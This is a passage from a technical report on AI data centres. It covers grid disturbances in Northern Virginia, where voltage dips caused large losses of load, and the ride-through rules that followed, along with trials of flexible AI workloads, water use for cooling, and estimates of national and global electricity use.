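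Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that IT equipment typically drops out when voltage falls to 50–70% of normal, depending on how long the dip lasts. The UPS protects the servers by taking over as soon as it detects a disturbance. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes how sites return to grid power. A battery UPS usually returns the servers to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, starts its engine at once, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

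Many sites also count voltage dips. After a set number within a minute, typically three, the control system moves the whole site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it. This makes sense for the owner. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a transfer to batteries costs the owner nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Sites that have started their diesel generators usually have to run them for 20–30 minutes before reconnecting to the grid.

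### Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. The breakers at the two ends of the line tried to reconnect it several times, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to 25–40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid. NERC found that utility equipment had disconnected none of it. About 1,260 MW dropped at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The dips caused by the reconnection attempts had triggered the data centres' dip counters.

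A similar fault on 17 February 2025 caused four dips, and most of the load again disconnected after the third. Cheerla and Yogarathnam put the loss at about 1,800 MW, while PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, gives about 1,500 MW.

The largest loss PJM has experienced came on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion Energy. A conductor pulled out of its fitting at 7:56 a.m., probably because loose bolts had let the joint overheat. The breakers cleared the fault in 33–50 milliseconds (two to three AC cycles), as designed, and then tried to reconnect the line. Data centres dropped 2,970 MW about 24 seconds after the fault, just after two more failed attempts to reconnect. The timing resembles that of the earlier events, which suggests that dip counters were again involved,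 but PJM and Dominion have not confirmed this.

A second loss followed about a minute later. The first had left lines lightly loaded, which raised the voltage above normal. Equipment at other sites treated the high voltage as a new disturbance and switched another 1,099 MW to backup power. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%, slightly less than the two losses combined. Dominion's load fell by 22%.

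When a grid loses load, its frequency rises, the opposite of what happens when it loses a power plant. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, above the normal 60 Hz, and PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. The data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but engineers have historically planned for suddenly losing large generators, not large customers.

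### Protection settings and the role of AI

These events don't show how AI workloads in particular behave, because the equipment that disconnected the sites protects web servers and accelerators alike, and neither NERC, PJM nor Dominion divides the lost load into AI and conventional computing. NERC (2026) found in a second incident review that cryptocurrency mines react similarly. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT has analysed 32 losses of at least 100 MW since January 2023. Mining was involved in 28 of them, and none involved a traditional data centre.

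AI affects the size of the risk. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, at about 1.2 GW with cooling, could on its own cause a loss nearly as large as that of July 2024 if it had the same settings as the sites in that incident and an operator did not change them. Savalia also argues that many sites disconnect at the same moment because companies have copied one reference design across campuses.

The settings differ enough to make a site's behaviour hard to predict. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe one site in Dominion's area that dropped about 20% of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds. A month later, the same site dropped its entire load during a shallower dip, to 75% for 75 milliseconds. An Ohio site stayed connected through four dips because its counter used different rules.

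Some owners have since changed their counters to ignore dips shorter than six cycles, or 100 milliseconds. None of the six dips in July 2024 would have counted under that rule. The 2026 fault was even shorter, yet thousands of megawatts of load still disconnected, so either many sites had kept their old settings or other protection equipment was responsible.

A site of about 200 MW in the western United States stayed connected and kept running when the voltage at its main switchboard fell by half. Its power supplies kept drawing the same power, so the current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes. Equipment has to withstand that extra current, which also puts more strain on a grid whose voltage is already low.

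### Rules for riding through a dip

Grid operators call the ability to stay connected during a disturbance ride-through. Their rules usually specify how deep and how long a dip a site must tolerate, and how quickly it must return to its earlier power:

| Place | Status | Time allowed to restore power |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 1 August 2026 | 90% within 2 seconds |
| Mid-Atlantic states (PJM) | Filed with the federal regulator on 16 November 2026 | 90% within 2 seconds, in the September proposal |
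| Australia | In force since 12 November 2026 for sites above 30 MW | 90% within 0.5 seconds, for disturbances up to 0.24 seconds |
| Ireland | In force since late October 2026 | 90% within 0.5 seconds |
| Denmark | In force since November 2024 | 80% within 5 seconds, 90% within 20 seconds |

A site in Texas must tolerate a quarter-second dip to between 20% and 50% of normal voltage. The July 2024 dips were about a quarter as long. The site may move its servers to batteries during the dip, but it must return to the grid within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that starts its diesel generators and waits 20 minutes before reconnecting would break every rule in the table.

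Older sites are exempt from some of these duties. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that the Texas rule exempts sites that were already operating, or had approval to connect, by 14 November 2025. The rule also exempts sites that had signed a connection agreement before that date. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would apply to existing sites when a modification takes them to 50 MW or more, and would set separate terms for projects already under way.

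Nationwide US standards are at an earlier stage. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert listing steps for utilities to take while it wrote binding standards, and in July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered it to file the first of them by the end of the year. NERC's board adopted these on 26 October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November. The standards are not yet enforceable because FERC still has to approve them.

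The draft standards that NERC (2026) opened for comment in August covered connection studies and modelling data, the exchange of operating data, and the coordination of protection settings. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100,000 volts or above. The drafts do not require any site to ride through a voltage dip, but NERC expects to set minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

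Compliance will cost owners money. Savalia lists fault recorders, commissioning tests at full load, and changes to firmware that manufacturers never meant customers to adjust. He says some existing sites cannot ride through grid disturbances at all without a redesign.

### Models that nobody has tested on a new event

Operators check most sites against these rules by simulation, since few can stage a fault on a live grid. The results are only as accurate as the model of the site. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed the evidence in November 2026 and found no model of a particular data centre that had been finalised and then successfully tested against a measured disturbance not used to build it.

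A standard industry model failed two comparisons with real events when run with its default settings. In one, the simulated current was off by 112% for a deep dip and 22% for a shallow one. Researchers then adjusted the model separately for each event, which cut the errors to 9% and 6.6%. This shows that the model can reproduce past events when adjusted to each one, but not that it can predict future ones.

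The new rules depend on the weakest parts of the models. Standard models do not track earlier dips, so they cannot represent a dip counter, and typical settings assume that a site takes 13 to 23.5 seconds to regain 90% of its power. Modelling one site at a time would also have missed the second wave of July 2026, which started because the first had raised the voltage. One person classified all the evidence for the review, but a single counterexample would be enough to overturn the review's main finding.

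Developers cannot provide measurements from a site until it is running. NERC advises planners who do not know a site's settings to assume that it disconnects whenever the voltage falls below 70% for 20 milliseconds and stays off for the rest of the simulation. This assumption gives owners a reason to supply better data.

### Cutting power on request

The first published field trial took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025. Colangelo and colleagues (*Nature Energy*) ran a representative mix of AI jobs on a cluster of 256 GPUs in a commercial data centre. When the grid reached its peak, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours. The software slowed or paused jobs that users had marked as flexible and kept the others within agreed performance limits. It needed no batteries or hardware changes.

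A December 2025 trial in London tested faster responses. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes how Emerald AI's software controlled 96 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a site run by the cloud company Nebius. EPRI and the grid company National Grid simulated emergencies and sent the cluster more than 200 power targets, all of which it met. In the emergency tests, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. High-priority jobs ran at full speed while flexible ones slowed down. National Grid's strategy chief said the team had measured the power of all the IT equipment, whereas earlier US trials had covered only the GPUs.

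One test recreated the half-time break in a 2021 football match between England and Germany, when viewers switched on their kettles and raised British electricity demand by about 1 GW. At roughly 1.1 kW per chip, the London GPUs could draw a little over 100 kW, so a 30% cut would reduce demand by about 32 kW. Offsetting the full 1 GW would take about 30,000 such clusters making the same cut.

Everyone involved had an interest in a good result. Emerald AI sells the software, Nvidia and Nebius benefit if flexible sites can connect to the grid sooner, and National Grid would have to build less equipment for peak demand. Nvidia's account omits how long the deepest cuts lasted and how much the flexible jobs slowed. The two trials show that the software can follow instructions on a few hundred GPUs running test workloads, but they do not show what paying customers would accept at a site a thousand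 times larger. Emerald AI and Nvidia planned to open a commercial site using the same approach in Virginia in 2026.

Forty seconds is fast enough for a forecast peak but too slow for the first moments after a fault. Kim (2026), in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*, simulated a much faster service that raises demand instead of cutting it. After a fault, a power plant that can no longer export all its output speeds up and may fall out of step with the grid. A nearby data centre could absorb some of the surplus by starting paused training jobs. In simulations, including one of the Korean grid, this let plants run at higher output without losing stability.

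The extra load had to arrive within about 0.05 to 0.07 seconds in the main simulations, and later starts helped less. Kim assumed that the load appears in a single step and did not model how a real cluster starts work, so nobody yet knows whether a site could add load that quickly. The site would also have to keep chips and grid capacity free for this.

### The price of flexibility

The case for flexible AI load is that training runs and unattended agents can pause, while conventional cloud contracts leave little room for interruptions. A partial cut in power also lowers output by a smaller percentage than it lowers power use.

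The main objection to pausing AI chips is the income lost while they sit idle. Suppose an accelerator earns its owner $2 an hour and the site uses 1.28 kW to run it, the average for an H100 based on Epoch AI's factors. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, pausing it for an hour saves at most 13 cents of electricity and loses $2 of income. To break even, the owner would need the utility to pay about $1.46 for each kilowatt-hour avoided, almost 15 times the price of the electricity.

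Owners could still make more money overall if flexibility got them a grid connection sooner. If the site paused for 22 hours a year, the figure in the US grid study that Epoch AI cites, the accelerator would earn $44 less a year, or 0.25% of its income. One extra month of operation would earn about $1,460, as much as the accelerator would lose in 33 years of such pauses. The argument is weaker for a site that already has its connection, or one that has to stop for hundreds of hours a year.

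Live inference is harder to move, because users are waiting and a service may need its spare machines when demand on the grid is high. Operators can send requests to another region if it has free capacity, or slow the chips slightly, as in Microsoft's tests. Deeper cuts in power use would have to come from other work on the same site.

The software cannot slow only a few of the GPUs in a single giant training run, as it can with the mixed jobs in Phoenix and London. The operator has to slow or pause the whole run, gradually enough to stay within the utility's limits on sudden drops in power demand.

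Conventional sites can also offer some flexibility by deliberately using their backup power. The Norwegian grid operator Statnett tested this with a data centre's UPS in 2018. The batteries responded quickly but could not sustain their response for the required 30 seconds. Diesel generators can run for hours, but they burn fuel and cause local pollution. Data centres in Virginia have already moved thousands of megawatts to backup power within two minutes, but Savalia warns that utilities will hesitate to pay for flexibility from an industry that keeps disconnecting without being asked.

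## Cooling and water

A rack that draws 100 kW gives off about 100 kW of heat, which the cooling system must continuously move outdoors. The amount of water this takes depends mainly on the equipment that releases the heat outside.

### Denser racks

Accelerator racks already draw more than 100 kW, compared with about 30 kW for racks of CPU servers. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. At that rate, a rack drawing just over 100 kW would be replaced by one drawing more than 400 kW. A single rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the peak demand of 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

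Air carries little heat for its volume. Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 kJ, while warming just a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kJ. If the cooling air warms by 15 °C, a 30 kW rack needs about 1.7 cubic metres of it per second and a 200 kW rack needs about 11. Water that warms by 10 °C could cool the 200 kW rack at less than 5 litres per second.

Operators therefore pump liquid through metal plates attached to the accelerators and CPUs. Fans still cool the other parts. Air removes about 20% or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how data centres affect public water systems.

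### From the rack to the outdoors

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, describes a typical large cooling system as three connected loops. The first carries heat away from the racks in air or liquid. The second, usually chilled water, carries that heat to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that uses a lot of electricity. The third carries the heat from the chiller to equipment outdoors.

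The outdoor equipment uses most of the water. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air and some of the water evaporates. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and evaporates no water, although some models spray water into the incoming air on hot days. Other data centres blow filtered outside air straight through the servers and add water to cool it only when the weather is hot.

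Companies often describe AI sites as having "closed-loop" cooling, which means that the liquid recirculates. A site with a closed loop at the chips can still evaporate water in a cooling tower outside. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data centre takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, an amount that cooling towers at the same site could evaporate in less than half a day.

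Liquid cooling can save water and electricity because the liquid supplied to chips can be warmer than the air supplied to air-cooled servers. A dry cooler can bring liquid to within about 5 °C of the outdoor temperature. If the chips accept liquid at 45 °C, the dry cooler can provide all the cooling until the outdoor temperature reaches 40 °C, and the chiller can stay off. Air-cooled servers require cooler air, so they need a chiller or evaporation for more of the year.

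PUE can understate this saving because fans inside a rack count as IT equipment. For example, a hall that uses 100 kW for servers, including 10 kW for their fans, and another 10 kW for cooling and power conversion has a PUE of 1.10. If liquid cooling cuts fan power by 8 kW and cooling and power conversion still use 10 kW, total power falls from 110 to 102 kW, but PUE rises to 1.11.

### The water that a kilowatt-hour evaporates

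Evaporating a litre of water at about 30 °C absorbs 2.43 megajoules (MJ), and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ:

water evaporated = 3.6 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat

The tower must also release the heat from the chiller's own electricity. If a site uses 0.2 kWh of electricity for cooling per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, the tower has to release 1.2 kWh, which would evaporate about 1.8 litres of water. In cool weather, the tower releases part of the heat by warming the air and evaporates less. Actual water use is close to these estimates. Han and colleagues cite a large colocation company, which rents data-centre space to other firms, that averaged 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy at its evaporatively cooled sites in 2024.

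Monthly water use above 9 litres per kilowatt-hour has been reported in Arizona. Server heat could account for only about a sixth of that, so the sites probably lost water in other ways or had metering problems.

A cooling tower takes in more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. If they let the minerals become C times as concentrated as in the supply, then

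water taken in = water evaporated × C ÷ (C − 1)

At C = 4, a tower that evaporates 1.5 litres takes in 2 litres and drains 0.5. Withdrawal is the water taken from a source or a utility, and consumption is the part that does not return, here 75% of the withdrawal. Han and colleagues found that data centres typically consume 70–90% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for the average customer of a US public water system. Comparing a data centre's consumption with household withdrawal is misleading because most household water returns through the sewer.

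### Water used by power plants

Many power plants also evaporate water to cool themselves. Masanet combines both uses in one equation:

total water = IT energy × WUE + IT energy × PUE × water per kilowatt-hour generated

The water used to generate electricity varies widely. Power plants that burn fuel or use nuclear energy consume up to about 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, but some withdraw more than 200 litres and return nearly all of it to a river or lake. Estimates for hydropower depend on how analysts treat evaporation from reservoirs. One US source gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if analysts attribute all the evaporation to electricity. The figure falls to 4.3 litres if they subtract what the land would have lost without the dam and divide the rest among all the reservoir's uses. Masanet found that 85% of the studies that include power plants neither mention hydropower nor explain how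 they treat it.

US studies use national averages of 1.11 to 7.6 litres for the water that power plants consume per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy and have a PUE of 1.09. At those averages, power plants consume another 1.2 to 8.3 litres. Most of the power plants' water is not drinking water, so its use puts little strain on a town's supply, but it can affect rivers and lakes.

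### What operators report

| Operator | WUE (litres per kWh of IT energy) | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.15 (2024) | 1.09 |
| Microsoft | 0.27 (2025) | 1.17 |
| Amazon | 0.12 (2025) | – |
| Five large US operators, average (2024) | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Seven colocation companies, US average (2024) | 0.65 | 1.35 |

Google's figures come from Elsworth and colleagues, and the two averages from Han and colleagues, who estimated some of the inputs. Microsoft's WUE comes from Priest and Solomon (2026), in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, and its PUE from Oladimeji (2026), in *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion*. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives Amazon's figure and calls it seven times better than an industry average of 0.84, but it is only about five times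 better than Han and colleagues' averages.

Companies also define WUE differently. One operator in Han and colleagues' sample divides the water it withdraws by IT energy, while others divide the water they consume by IT energy. At a typical site, using withdrawal gives a WUE one third higher.

A company's average can hide large differences between its sites. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists electricity use and water withdrawals by location for the year to June 2025. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio similar to WUE, but based on withdrawals and total electricity:

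| Location | Electricity (GWh) | Water withdrawn (million litres) | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 | 362 | 0.12 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 | 420 | 0.29 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 981 | 1.03 |
| Singapore | 339 | 423 | 1.25 |

Phoenix withdrew almost nine times as much water per kilowatt-hour as Boydton, and about 75 times as much as Dublin. Priest and Solomon explain that most of Microsoft's sites cool their servers with outside air and use water only above 29.4 °C. Temperatures exceed that threshold less than 5% of the time in Dublin, typically 10% in Virginia, and up to 40% in the hottest places, such as Phoenix.

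### Saving water with electricity

For each kilowatt-hour of IT energy, Microsoft's average site uses 0.08 kWh more overhead energy than Google's and 0.88 litres less water. Climate and building design account for some of the difference, so this comparison is only a rough measure of the trade-off between energy and water.

A better comparison comes from Nevada, where one company runs two data centres, one that mostly avoids evaporative cooling and one that relies on it. The first had a PUE 6.4–10.2% higher over the year, according to Han and colleagues. At a PUE of 1.09, an 8% increase would add about 0.09 kWh of overhead for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy. A 100 MW IT load would need about 9 MW more power on average, but would save around 1.3 billion litres of water a year if evaporation took 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Generating the extra electricity would offset part of that saving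 by consuming between 0.1 and 0.7 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, at the US averages above.

Cooling a data centre without evaporation saves water but uses more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when the grid is also busiest. Technology companies say that evaporative cooling cuts a data centre's electricity demand by 25–35% at such times. One of these companies, which is building a campus in Louisiana, has pledged up to $400 million for local water infrastructure.

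### AI and conventional servers per kilowatt-hour

The water needed to remove a kilowatt-hour of heat depends on the cooling system and the climate, not on whether the heat comes from a GPU or a database server. AI racks can use less water because liquid-cooled chips run well with warm liquid. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a design for AI data centers that evaporates no water for cooling in normal operation.

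With liquid cooling, AI servers can use less water than conventional ones. The operator of a planned AI site in Wisconsin asked the utility for up to 2.6 million litres of water a day, all of it to cool the site's non-AI servers, according to Han and colleagues. But liquid cooling doesn't guarantee low water use. A company building a data centre for AI and other services in Indiana has secured up to 30 million litres a day for the hottest weather, even though the servers will have closed-loop liquid cooling.

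Company totals suggest that growth in computing affects water use more than any difference between AI and conventional servers. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 and its water consumption rose 34%, to about 41 billion litres, so water per kilowatt-hour barely changed. In Microsoft's 2025 fiscal year, electricity use rose 24%, water withdrawals 14% and water consumption 22%. Microsoft claims a 25% improvement since 2022 in water withdrawn per megawatt, but its water consumption per kilowatt-hour fell by only about 2% in the latest year. Amazon's water use fell 2% in 2025, although it added many data centres that year.

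These totals include both AI and conventional computing, so they don't show how much water AI servers use. The evidence suggests that AI raises water use mainly by increasing electricity use, and that dense racks could lower water use per kilowatt-hour if operators choose dry cooling.

### Water per request

Google calculates water per prompt by multiplying the energy of the IT equipment by its WUE. The median text prompt uses 0.24 Wh, of which 0.02 Wh is building overhead, so (0.24 − 0.02) × 1.15 gives about 0.25 millilitres (mL). Google publishes 0.26 mL, or five drops, from unrounded inputs. Other published figures, which Elsworth and colleagues collected, differ greatly:

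| Source | Service or model | Water per response (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Gemini Apps, median text prompt | 0.26 |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | ChatGPT, average query | 0.3 |
| Mistral, 2025 | Mistral Large 2, 400-token answer | 45 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3 in Microsoft's US data centres | 10–50 |

Li and colleagues estimated that every 10 to 50 medium-length answers use 500 mL of water. That is 10 to 50 mL per answer, roughly 40 to 190 times Google's figure.

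The two estimates differ partly because Li and colleagues count the water used by power plants and Google does not. Adding 1.11 to 7.6 litres per kilowatt-hour for electricity generation raises the water use of Google's prompt to between 0.5 and 2.1 mL, two to eight times the published figure.

Changes in models and software explain more. Google's median prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as a year later, while its WUE stayed the same, so the May 2024 prompt would have consumed about 8.6 mL on site. Including water used by power plants, the total would have been 17 to 69 mL, which overlaps the range from Li and colleagues. GPT-3 is even older, from 2020. Age and power-plant water together can therefore account for the whole gap, but the calculation cannot separate the model's effect from those of the hardware and answer length.

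Mistral's figure of 45 mL is as recent as Google's, so its age does not explain the difference. At Google's WUE, 45 mL would correspond to about 39 Wh of IT energy, but the highest of Bahi's 33 estimates for a short chat answer is 3.3 Wh. Most of Mistral's water was therefore probably used outside the data centre. The figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which usually includes power generation and equipment manufacturing.

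Longer tasks use more water, in proportion to the energy they use. A coding-agent task that uses 150 Wh, Bahi's reference value, would consume about 160 mL on site at Google's WUE and about 35 mL at Microsoft's.

### Water for a training run

Masanet's equation can also turn energy estimates for training runs into water estimates. The table assumes a PUE of 1.2, which gives IT energy of about 33 GWh for Llama 3.1 405B and 263 GWh for Grok 4:

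| Water consumed (million litres) | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| On site, at Amazon's average of 0.12 litres per kWh | 4 | 32 |
| On site, at 1.55 litres per kWh (evaporative cooling) | 50 | 407 |
| At power plants, at 1.11 litres per kWh | 43 | 350 |
| At power plants, at 7.6 litres per kWh | 296 | 2,394 |

Estimates of the water used on site to train Grok 4 range from about 13 to 160 Olympic swimming pools of 2.5 million litres each, so where and when a developer trains a model can change its on-site water use more than tenfold. These figures are calculated from energy estimates and have the same gaps and uncertainty.

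### National totals

Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres withdrew 94 to 110 billion litres on site in 2024 and consumed 73 to 86 billion. If water use per kilowatt-hour stays the same, consumption would reach 240 to 430 billion litres in 2030. Data centres would then account for 0.6–1.1% of total withdrawals and 4–7% of total consumption for US public water systems. If operators cut their water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% a year, consumption in 2030 would be roughly half as high.

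Other assumptions give very different totals. Masanet combined the lowest and highest inputs in the US studies to see how far apart estimates for 2030 could be:

| Input for 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| IT electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE × water per kWh generated | 1.15 | 13.3 |
| Total water consumed (trillion litres) | 0.4 | 9.7 |

The highest total is 24 times the lowest. Neither is a forecast, and the high one is especially doubtful because it assumes that most servers will still be air-cooled and its figure for power plants is based on data from 1995–2000. Differences in electricity demand account for only a factor of two, so better data on cooling and power plants would narrow the range more than a better forecast of computing.

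### The hottest day

Annual water use is a poor guide to whether a town can supply a data centre, because water utilities size their pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. A customer's peaking factor is its use on that day divided by its average daily use.

Han and colleagues calculate the water capacity needed to cool a 100 MW IT load with cooling towers. They assume an average WUE of 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour and a peaking factor of 2.5, so peak consumption is 3 litres per kilowatt-hour. They also assume that 75% of the water withdrawn is consumed, so peak withdrawal is 4 litres per kilowatt-hour. The load uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it would need 9.6 million litres on the peak day.

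A site that evaporates water only in hot weather uses less over the year but has a higher peaking factor, the ratio of peak-day to average-day use. Han and colleagues put the factor at about 6.5 for one large data centre in Iowa. The Wisconsin site would use water for at most 480 hours a year, so it would average only about 87,000 litres a day but could need 30 times as much on its peak day. A site with a low annual WUE can therefore still place a large demand on the local water system.

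US data centres could need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new water capacity by 2030 if their water use per kilowatt-hour doesn't fall. By comparison, New York City's supply averages about 3.8 billion litres a day. Han and colleagues assume a national peaking factor of 4.5, and few operators publish the peak figures that could confirm it.

### Loudoun County and Phoenix

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. In 2024 the data centres served by the county's water utility had an IT load of about 4,000 MW and withdrew 41 million litres of water on their peak day. That is only about 0.43 litres per kilowatt-hour, because many of them use dry cooling.

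If all of them had used evaporative cooling, Han and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 76 to 190 million litres on the peak day. The utility could treat 265 million litres a day in 2022 and already supplied up to 155 million, which left at most about 110 million for new demand. That would cover the lower estimate but not the higher. Based on the Nevada figures, dry cooling for 4,000 MW of IT load would use very roughly 300 to 450 MW more power on average than evaporative cooling, and the gap would be larger on hot days.

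In dry regions, the yearly total matters as well as the peak. Half of Microsoft's withdrawals in its 2025 fiscal year came from areas with high water stress. Its Phoenix sites used about 2.6% of the company's electricity but 7% of its water. Priest and Solomon report that better control of temperature and humidity improved WUE there by 23% in one year.

Some operators still cool by evaporation but use less drinking water. Recycled or other non-potable water makes up 74% of Microsoft's supply in Quincy, 79% in San Antonio and 99% in Singapore. This eases the demand on drinking-water plants, but the water still evaporates and is no longer available for other uses. According to Elsworth and colleagues, all new Google data centres in locations with high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation.

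Companies also pay for projects that return water to rivers and aquifers. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the amount returned in 2025 at 78% of its freshwater consumption. These projects can help a region's water supply over a year, but they do not give treatment plants and pipes more capacity to meet demand during a heatwave. Local authorities have started to respond. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 Detroit's city council passed a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centres, and a nearby utility suspended supply to one data centre for 12 months.

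## National and global estimates of electricity use

No country meters the electricity that AI uses, and few meter data centres as a group, so national and global totals are estimates. Analysts multiply the number of servers in operation by the power they draw, add up company and utility records, or project from planned sites.

### Counting servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, bases its estimates on equipment shipments. In outline:

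electricity = servers in use × average power per server × PUE × hours

Analysts calculate the number of servers in use by subtracting retired machines from total past shipments. They do this for each type of server, then add storage and network equipment.

Average power is the least certain input to these estimates. For example, 500,000 servers with eight H100s each, running all year in buildings with a PUE of 1.2, would use about 40 TWh if they averaged 7.7 kW each, as in a large training benchmark. At their rated 10.2 kW, they would use 54 TWh. If they sat idle 30% of the time, at the 1.86 kW that Latif and colleagues measured, and averaged 7.7 kW otherwise, they would use 31 TWh.

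Shipment counts have other gaps. Google designs its own TPUs and does not sell them as ordinary server parts, so analysts have to estimate their number from suppliers' output. Some chips sit in storage until a building or grid connection is ready. Sales records show who bought a server but not always which country it runs in. The method is also limited to short-term projections, because forecasts of hardware production extend only three to five years.

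### Adding up records

With meter readings, analysts don't have to guess data centres' average power. Ireland's statistics office matches electricity meters to known data centres, and found that these centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. Most countries have no such data, so analysts add up the figures companies publish, such as Microsoft's electricity use by location.

Many data centre operators publish no electricity figures, and those that do rarely separate AI from other computing. When one company rents space in another's building, both may report the same electricity, or neither may. Utilities often class a data centre as an ordinary commercial customer and keep its consumption confidential.

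Utility sales also exclude electricity that a site generates for itself. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview, which found that a third of planned US data centres will get power from generators on their own side of the utility's meter ("behind the meter"). The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and calculates that a site relying on gas has to build 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand. These figures suggest that on-site gas could serve 9 to 21 GW of demand, or roughly 80 to 180 TWh a year if the demand were constant.

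### Projecting from construction plans

EPRI starts from a list of US data centres that are operating, under construction or planned, and assumes that a certain share of each group will be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the shares:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
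| Low | Most | 25% | – | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The scenarios range from about 380 to 790 TWh, compared with 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from the assumed percentages of planned sites.

In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues estimate IT equipment capacity at 35 to 44 GW in 2024 and 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Their 2024 energy estimate is equivalent to an average draw of 20 to 22 GW including cooling, or 46–63% of IT capacity. The same calculation for 2030 gives 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one. Part of the projected growth therefore comes from sites running closer to capacity, and the projection would be lower if sites stayed as lightly used as in 2024.

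### Why announced projects overstate demand

Developers have announced far more capacity than they are likely to use. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. If all of them were built and drew 70% of that on average, they would use about 307 TWh a year, roughly as much as the country generates.

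The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, found that planned data center projects in some of the main growth markets would need more power than today's peak demand if developers completed them all, as reported in Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 GW, an average of around 540 MW each.

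Some of these projects will never be built. A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever power is available first. Other projects will lose their financing or fail to get permits. EPRI therefore counts at most 30% of the projects in early planning.

Completed sites also use less than their announced capacity. Owners often request a larger grid connection than they need at first, then install servers over several years. Even a full site usually peaks below its stated maximum, because its servers do not all draw their rated power at once. EPRI therefore advises planners to treat announced capacity as an indicator of planned projects, not as a forecast of peak load.

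The list of announced projects can also be incomplete. Developers can build the largest campuses in under two years, so some of the capacity running in 2030 may not appear in any plan yet. This error is probably much smaller than the overstatement, at least for the next few years.

### The world total

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50%, to about 155 TWh. By these figures, AI-focused sites used about 103 TWh in 2024 and all other sites about 311 TWh. Consumption at the other sites grew by about 6%, and AI-focused sites accounted for almost three quarters of the total increase.

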